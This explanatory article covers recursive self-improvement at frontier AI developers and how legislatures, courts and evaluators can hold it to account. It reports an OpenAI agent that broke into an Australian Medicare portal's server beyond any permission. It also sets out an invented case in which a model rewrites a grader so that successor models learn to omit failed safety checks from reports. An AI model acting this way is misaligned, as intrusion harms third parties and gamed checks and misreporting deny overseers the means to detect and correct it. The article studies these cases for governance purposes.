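# Public accountability and institutional control of self-improving AI systems

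## What it means for AI systems to improve themselves

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. It takes place mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. By late 2026, both companies were using their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Whether legislatures, regulators, courts and the public can hold that work to account depends first on how much of it people still do, and which parts.

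The idea began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good concluded that the machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

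Current definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much people may still contribute. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, applies it to any system that improves its own architecture, training or code and then uses the improved version to improve further. The institute expects this to happen gradually, without a single breakthrough. Under Anthropic's definition, recursive self-improvement has not happened yet, so a rule that applied only from that point would not cover current practice. Under the broader definition, it is already under way, and the useful measure to watch is AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development work that AI systems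 do, with or without human direction.

Davidson and colleagues add that AI could improve software, chip designs and chip production. They expect the software loop to come first, because the work is entirely virtual and the delays are shortest. The companies' evidence so far is almost all about software.

### Three things that share a name

A language model that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it improves only its output. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, do not change, so the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 research papers and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed standard outside the system, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Some of these methods change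 the weights by training a model on data it produced itself. They work where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but degrade otherwise.

AI assistance to researchers is different because the product is a new model. A person picks a problem, an AI system does much of the work, and the finished model becomes a better assistant for the next round, so this is already a loop that includes people. Chen and colleagues distinguish a human *in* the loop, who reviews each change, from a human *on* the loop, who lets an automatic signal steer the work, audits the outcomes and decides on deployment. A company could truthfully report human oversight under either arrangement, though the person on the loop sees far less of what happened.

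In a closed loop, AI systems would choose what to work on, make the changes, judge them and build their successors, with no person reviewing the steps. In the most far-reaching version, they would also rewrite their own standard for what counts as better. Chen and colleagues found few published examples of closed loops of any kind. They also warn that outsiders know only what frontier developers publish about their internal work, so the small number of published examples is weak evidence about the most advanced work.

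### One development cycle, step by step

Building a model starts with deciding what to investigate, and people have kept more of this step than of most others. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company released on 6 September, its staff write that the choice of priorities still lies with people, who also pick the findings worth following up and determine whether a system is scaled up, paused or released. They also sorted the text that coding agents produced between January and August by type of work, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. (That measure counts volume. A decision about what to study takes few words, so the measure may understate whatever influence agents have on it.)

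Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models judge what a researcher should do next. Its staff took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, and showed Claude models only what came before. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the person's or the model's next step was better. Anthropic reports that this judge preferred the step from its best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. The sample favours the models because it includes only cases where the person had room to do better. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

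The change has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. These figures don't measure who decided what the code should do. People at Anthropic still set the goal, but they no longer need to work out how to reach it.

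Given a fixed goal, AI systems also run some kinds of experiment faster than people. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on how much it can speed up the code that trains a small model while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speed-up. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. However, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that it estimated would take a person four to eight hours.

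Judging what a result means is harder to delegate to AI, and the evidence on whether AI can do it is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

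*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues set agents to work without such a rubric. They gave the agents research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet published, and had those researchers grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the rest, persisting with approaches that were obviously not working. The study covers only two cases, but the contrast with Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the survey by Chen and colleagues, in which the strength of self-improvement tracks how well a machine can verify the answer.

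Ideas that survive go into a large training run, which Davidson and colleagues wrote in March 2025 took about three months for a leading model. Agents monitor these runs and help repair them. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. People decide when a run begins. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

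People also decide what to test, but AI systems do much of the grading. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, partly because human review has become a bottleneck. Automated systems also monitor AI agents, about 30,000 of which were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

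Humans still decide whether to release a model to the public, but a model can help build its successor before any customer has used it, and could do so even if the company never released it. Its contribution to the next model depends on internal deployment, which is the developer's use of the model inside the company, including for research. Anthropic's chart of code output, for example, marks separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and for its release.

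### What the companies report about the whole

Anthropic published its first figure for research as a whole, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3.

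The word "leads" is easy to misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes more than a quarter of the research as "driven by" Claude, which suggests that the model chose the direction, but by the index's definition a person wrote the prompt and supervised the result. Anthropic compiled the figure itself from internal work records, including Slack messages.

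OpenAI measures its progress against a target instead of an index. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI declared that it had met the intern goal, by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a little hard to reconcile with the intervention figures for much shorter tasks, although those figures cover six months and so include older models. The "automated AI researcher" due in March 2028 would be a larger step since, according to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions.

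Later statements, up to early December 2026, suggest that AI development is getting faster but still involves people. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated how much the company's progress had sped up. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI system can create its successor today, but that AI "may be capable of it in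 the near future", as quoted by Tech Trenches.

AI can speed up AI research without working autonomously. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic could meet this threshold even if a person supervised every project.

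Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, concluded in October that no disclosed system across the industry sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems matters because they also found that developers do not systematically report how much of the research and development work AI does.

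### Whose "self"?

Salvaggio objects to the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and asks what the "self" in it is. Today's agents are many copies of one trained model. For them to improve anything, something has to generate a signal of what counts as better, and something has to be able to change that signal. Citing a survey by Chen and colleagues, he notes that every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. He describes each substitute as a specific replacement installed for a specific task.

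When an AI system is said to improve itself, people still install the improvements. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, people picked the problem and wrote the rubric. In the ordinary development cycle, people at the company choose the priorities, start the training run and approve the release. Calling the whole arrangement a "self" leaves out those people and the firm that employs them, who are the ones a regulator or a court could question.

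Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether present methods can produce the judgement to choose good problems, but suspects that research taste may be one more capability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. It also argues that most progress in AI is incremental work of the kind Claude already does well, so each person would direct far more of it even if AI never acquires research taste. If this is right, the company would still make the decisions, but its staff would have examined a shrinking share of the work behind each one.

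## What accountability to a public institution requires

A company can owe someone an explanation of a decision even if its staff have examined little of the work behind it. Whether it does depends on who is entitled to ask and what can happen if the answer is poor. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, included both points in his definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

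A forum can be an institution, such as a parliament, court or audit office, or one person, such as a minister or journalist. The actor's obligation may be legal, but Bovens also counts informal obligations and even ones the actor takes on voluntarily, such as an audit. He thinks accountability also requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is only handing over information, though some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough. The forum need not punish anyone or act alone. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can put pressure on the minister who ignores it. Bad publicity and vetoes also count as consequences.

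The definition is so broad that almost any company that faces hostile questions in public is accountable to some degree. It is more useful for finding which part of a relationship is weak than for deciding whether a company is accountable.

### Accountability and its neighbours

A developer that publishes a long report on a new model is being transparent, but it gives an account in Bovens's sense only if a particular body, which he calls a forum, can question it about the report and act if the answers are bad. Publishing the report does not itself create a forum, but Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability because a forum needs the information.

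Accountability also differs from responsibility. Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch distinguishes *verantwoordelijkheid* from *verantwoording*, much as English distinguishes responsibility from accountability. Accountability requires a second party, whereas an actor can have a sense of responsibility with nobody watching. Safety describes the result, and a developer that answers to a dozen regulators can still build a dangerous model. A developer that answers to nobody may build a safe one, but outsiders would have little means of telling.

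Accountability is harder to distinguish from institutional control, which is an institution's power to direct, condition or stop conduct before or while it happens. Bovens regards accountability as a form of control in a wider sense, one that works after the fact through explanation and judgement. Orders, laws and financial incentives also direct conduct, but they can work without requiring anyone to justify anything to a forum. In practice accountability and institutional control overlap, since the prospect of a hostile judgement often leads people to change their plans in advance, provided they believe it will come. If a mistake is irreversible, judging it afterwards is a poor substitute for being able to prevent it.

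### What makes it public

Bovens was writing about officials and public agencies, which are public actors. Frontier developers are private companies, so their accountability is public only if the forum they answer to acts under public authority and itself answers to citizens. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and accountability runs back along the same chain. Everyone in the middle is a forum for those below and an actor before those above. A regulator in such a chain can demand explanations from a company, and a minister and parliament can demand them from the regulator. Courts fit this chain less well because judges mostly do not answer to voters directly, but they apply law that an elected legislature can change, and they usually give their reasons in public.

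A company's own board meets most of Bovens's definition. It can question the chief executive and dismiss them if their answers are bad. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so the accountability is private, and an outsider harmed by the company's model cannot make the board question the chief executive.

An evaluator invited by the company, such as METR, may learn more than other outsiders and can publish a damaging opinion. This relationship counts to some extent as accountability under Bovens's definition, because it combines a voluntary obligation with an informal consequence. But the company still decides whether to invite the evaluator, what to show it and whether to invite it back, and the evaluator is not accountable to voters.

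If a regulator has a legal power to demand documents, the company cannot simply decline. But a regulator with only this power can do no more about a serious fault than report it to somebody else. Its findings lead to accountability only if a minister, a prosecutor or a court acts on them.

A court can compel evidence, reach a decision and enforce it. Bovens calls legal accountability the most unambiguous kind, because courts judge conduct against detailed legal standards. Relying on such standards is also a weakness in a new field, where there may be no statute or precedent on what a careful developer does. A court also has to wait for someone to bring a case.

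### Six conditions

A public forum needs six things to hold AI development to account. Four follow from Bovens's definition of accountability: information about the conduct being explained, the ability to judge it, the authority to enforce the obligation to explain, and someone who can face the consequences. The forum also needs time and independence, which are not part of his definition, because the other four achieve little without them.

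- Information: a forum that does not know what the company did cannot ask about it.
- Judgement: a forum that cannot understand the explanation has to take the company's word for it, or reject it blindly.
- Authority: if the company is free to refuse, its account is a favour, and it can stop giving one when the questions become awkward.
- Time: a verdict that arrives once the conduct is irreversible cannot change the outcome.
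- A party on whom consequences fall: if no person or organisation stands to lose anything, the verdict is just an opinion.
- Independence: a forum that relies on the company for money, expertise or political support has reasons to find in its favour whatever the evidence.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political theorists have mostly taken the ability to judge for granted, because theories of legitimate government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar cognitive abilities. Legislatures can delegate power to a central bank because they can follow its work well enough to assess it and, if necessary, take the power back. Rost's main concern is a hypothetical superintelligence with authority over people, which is very different from a company using coding agents. But a legislature that oversees such a company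 also needs to follow the work, or at least to have advisers who can.

### One case, stage by stage

In 2026 an Australian case went through all the stages of Bovens's definition, largely in public. It concerns the conduct of an AI agent that was researching medical spending, and does not involve self-improvement.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model tried to access non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages, the attempt failed and the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent got the portal's server to run its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings,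 listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach, and OpenAI did not know about it until it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the breach happened while the company was evaluating an unreleased model, and that the review followed its agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a US technology firm. Nobody in Canberra could have asked about the breach in the weeks before OpenAI found it.

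OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell anyone in the Australian government. At 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The government took nine days from the email's arrival to tell the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

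The weakest element at this stage was the obligation to report. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone. The process might never have begun if OpenAI had not disclosed the breach.

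Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. On 6 October a joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it should have told them sooner and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than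 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

This stage worked best. The committee asked why the company had waited and got an answer it could test, because people had decided to wait and one of their senior colleagues was in the room.

Several parties judged the incident. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called it "utterly unacceptable", and the government commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Citizens could therefore read what the government planned to do, but not the findings behind it. They learned more on 23 November, when a minister released the emails and text messages at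 the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Here the government was the actor and parliament the forum, and the documents revealed the government's own delays as well as OpenAI's.

By early December OpenAI had faced no formal penalty. The federal police said they had received no report of a crime and had opened no investigation, and it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI did suffer bad publicity, which satisfies Bovens's definition. It also said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents, but it had chosen to do so. The heavier consequences would apply to later conduct. The government plans a safety regulator, compulsory and rapid reporting of incidents, independent tests of models, and financial penalties that it has not yet specified.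 It is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. The breach was only part of the reason for the bill, since the government had said in July, before it knew what had happened, that it would try to legislate national AI standards.

Existing institutions arguably coped with the breach. Within two months of the email, a committee had questioned a senior executive and the government had promised a regulator and compulsory reporting. But their task was much easier because the breach had a date and an identifiable victim, the agent left traces that the company could find, and it did little damage in the meantime.

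### The same stages, two generations later

Suppose a model, A, helps train its successor, B. Engineers ask A to make the training more efficient, and among hundreds of changes A rewrites the program that grades B's practice answers. The new grader gives full marks to reports that leave out failed checks. B scores well and nobody notices anything wrong. B then produces training material for the next model, C, which learns the same habit more strongly. A year after C's release, customers discover that it has been leaving failed safety checks out of its maintenance reports. The example is invented, though AI systems already write training code and produce training data.

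The first requirement to fail is information. In the Medicare case, the agent entered someone else's server, which a reviewer who looked could recognise as wrong. In the invented case, A's rewrite stayed inside the company, passed its tests and harmed nobody at the time. A duty to report incidents would not have caught it, because for two generations there was no incident to report. The company could search its old records, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI used its own AI models to help with that search, and here those models might be B and C, which have learned to leave out failures.

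Questioning also becomes less effective. Kwon could explain the delay because people had caused it, but nobody at the invented company decided to reward incomplete reports. Its executive could truthfully tell a committee that an AI system proposed the change, the tests passed and an engineer approved the batch. That answer describes the procedure but gives no reason for the change that the committee could challenge.

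To reach a verdict, the committee would have to decide whether A's change caused C's flaw and whether a careful company would have caught it. The most direct test of the cause is to retrain B and C without the change, but a leading model took about three months to train in 2025. There may also be no settled practice for judging whether the company was careful enough. Meanwhile, the company has probably used C to help build D, so a full remedy could mean giving up several generations of models.

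Consequences are less affected, because the company still exists even if A and B are out of use and the engineers have left. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty outsiders have in working out who inside an organisation did what. He describes an organisation's conduct as often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". One way round this is to hold the organisation itself to account, without settling which person was to blame. A court could do this with the invented company too, and make it pay. But the penalty would not so easily change how the company behaves if neither the court nor the company can connect it to a choice that anyone made.

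Rost expects this kind of joint failure in the far more extreme case of a superintelligent governor. Checks that look independent would stop working at the same time because they all rely on people's ability to follow what the system does. In the invented case, the checks failed without superintelligence because nobody examined a change closely and its effects took a long time to appear.

Bovens observes that human officials also leave their posts before it becomes obvious that their ideas did not work, so the predicament is not entirely new. If the company had logged each change to B's training, and a named engineer had understood and approved the new grader, a committee would have a record to study and a person to question. Good records would not help with changes that no engineer could have understood. For those, a public body would need some power over the training itself, such as a right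 to require tests before B takes part in building C. Such control does not depend on anyone tracing a flaw back from C to A.

### Why elected governments should have a say

All of this assumes that public institutions have some claim to oversee AI research. That claim is open to doubt, because few legislators know how to train a model and many of the people who do know how work for the developers. Rost cites the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that voters are so poorly informed that restricting political participation in favour of those who know more would be justifiable. One could similarly argue for leaving control to markets. Customers and investors lose money on bad products and can leave quickly, whereas Australia's government announced in July 2026 that it planned to legislate and does not expect to bring a bill to parliament until 2027.

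Democratic theorists can accept most of this objection's claims about knowledge and still reject its conclusion. David Estlund calls the step from "she knows better" to "she has a right to rule" the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs without gaining any right to perform it against the patient's will. Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Rule by experts would fail that requirement even if it produced good policy. Hélène Landemore also disputes the premise about knowledge, since she thinks a diverse group deliberating together can outperform individual experts. On a more practical level, Robert Dahl doubted that any group of guardians could have the knowledge and virtue the role requires.

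A developer can object that these arguments concern political power, whereas it does research and governs nobody. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom answers this objection better. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if it never does. Effective control over that capacity, including a means to contest its use, protects people; the holder's good intentions are not enough. A company whose agents can enter a government's servers by accident has some capacity of this kind. The same point counts against relying on markets. Services Australia could not have avoided the breach by taking its business elsewhere, because it was exposed to the agent as a website owner, not as a customer.

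If this is right, citizens need some effective way to contest what frontier developers do, but voters and ministers need not choose research methods themselves. A legislature could delegate the oversight of AI research to specialists, just as democracies let central banks set interest rates but keep the power to question them and change their mandates. A government's claim to oversee the research depends on its answering to the people the research affects, so the claim is weaker where elections are unfair or officials act in secret. Borders also complicate the claim, since OpenAI is an American company and the Australians whose government websites its agents entered have no vote in the United States.

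## What outsiders can find out about AI development

Citizens can hardly contest research they know nothing about. Until November 2026, most of what the public knew about the pace of research inside frontier developers came from the developers, and even specialists struggled to interpret some of it. For example, one claim in circulation was that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher had to ask what the number meant and how far Anthropic stood behind it. It could mean that AI assistance was worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they actually worked. The researcher thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

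Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him, and nobody can check the assumption about quality without seeing the code. Surveys don't settle the matter either. When METR (2026) asked people about their use of AI tools, they reported a median threefold increase in speed but a median increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. A developer could therefore publish very different numbers for the same workforce, depending on whether it asked about speed or value.

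### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better evidence when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI usage and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR also lists measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of its acceleration, and forecasts for future models. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

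The most valuable material may have been the scores for models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the staff who worked on it had come to believe that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this estimate to well-specified tasks and called it highly uncertain, saying that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Because research usually yields diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, METR would have expected a marked acceleration to require a notable increase in something else.

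### How METR computed the rate

The estimate of about two is an overall judgement that draws on everything METR saw. A narrower estimate, 1.9, comes from benchmark scores alone, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results from several tests into one score per model. With the models' scores set out by date, one can measure how many points a year the index gained before October 2025 and how many it has gained since. The acceleration is the second rate divided by the first:

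acceleration = points per year since October 2025 ÷ points per year before October 2025

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates a doubled rate of progress with an invented index whose annual gain rises from 15 points to 30. With the 1.9-fold increase that METR estimates, the annual gain would rise to 28.5 points, which is why METR could write that Anthropic had made roughly two years of past progress in one. This doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable or that new ones will come out twice as often.

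The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. That range reflects statistical noise under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model (the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that these internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed, though someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded this.

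When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations but did not determine which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is the scores catching up with the models' abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

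The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Once he allows for that gain, the rest of the line steepens much less. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison between companies using public data. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it.

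The index would have limits even if it were measured perfectly. It favours tasks that can be marked automatically, so it may overstate progress on the vague, lengthy problems that make up much of research. METR worries about this, but also that the index has at times understated growth in models' real-world abilities. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not sped up much even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. The ratio also assumes that a point at the top of the scale is equal to a point at the bottom, and it depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, ordinary progress afterwards would look fast.

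### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The trend line alone isn't enough to determine why progress sped up. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls that estimate substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

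Part of the case that AI caused the acceleration is its timing. The line steepens around October 2025, when, according to Rodriguez, Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. However, METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, which weakens the argument from timing.

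Most of the remaining published evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. One told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and even if employees were twelve times as productive, the company would not speed up twelvefold, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run. Anyone combining the twelvefold figure with a 1.9-fold one would need to know a lot about where that waiting occurs.

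METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further AI progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. METR Published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

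Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. He added that it might also show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

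His argument about safety is serious. If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it moves too fast, publishing a manual on how to do it would be unlikely to make it safer. But the commercial reason and the safety reason are both grounds for removing the same passages, so an outsider can't tell how much either contributed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. It had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October, ten days before METR published.

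METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. METR also acknowledges that the public cannot compare this evidence with evidence from elsewhere or reach its own view, and so must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

In response to Ord's objection, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord cannot check, because critics can examine only the published evidence. METR's defenders can therefore always answer a criticism of that evidence by appealing to what was redacted.

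Anthropic has not always used its powers to block or redact outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let the company veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Four companies took part in an earlier exercise on the risk of AI agents operating without permission, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reports that, apart from stated exceptions, no important evidence was missing. The heavy redactions were in material about what speeds up research.

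### The August Risk Report in two versions

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written in private. On 14 August, Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers posed by its models, and gave METR a private version. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

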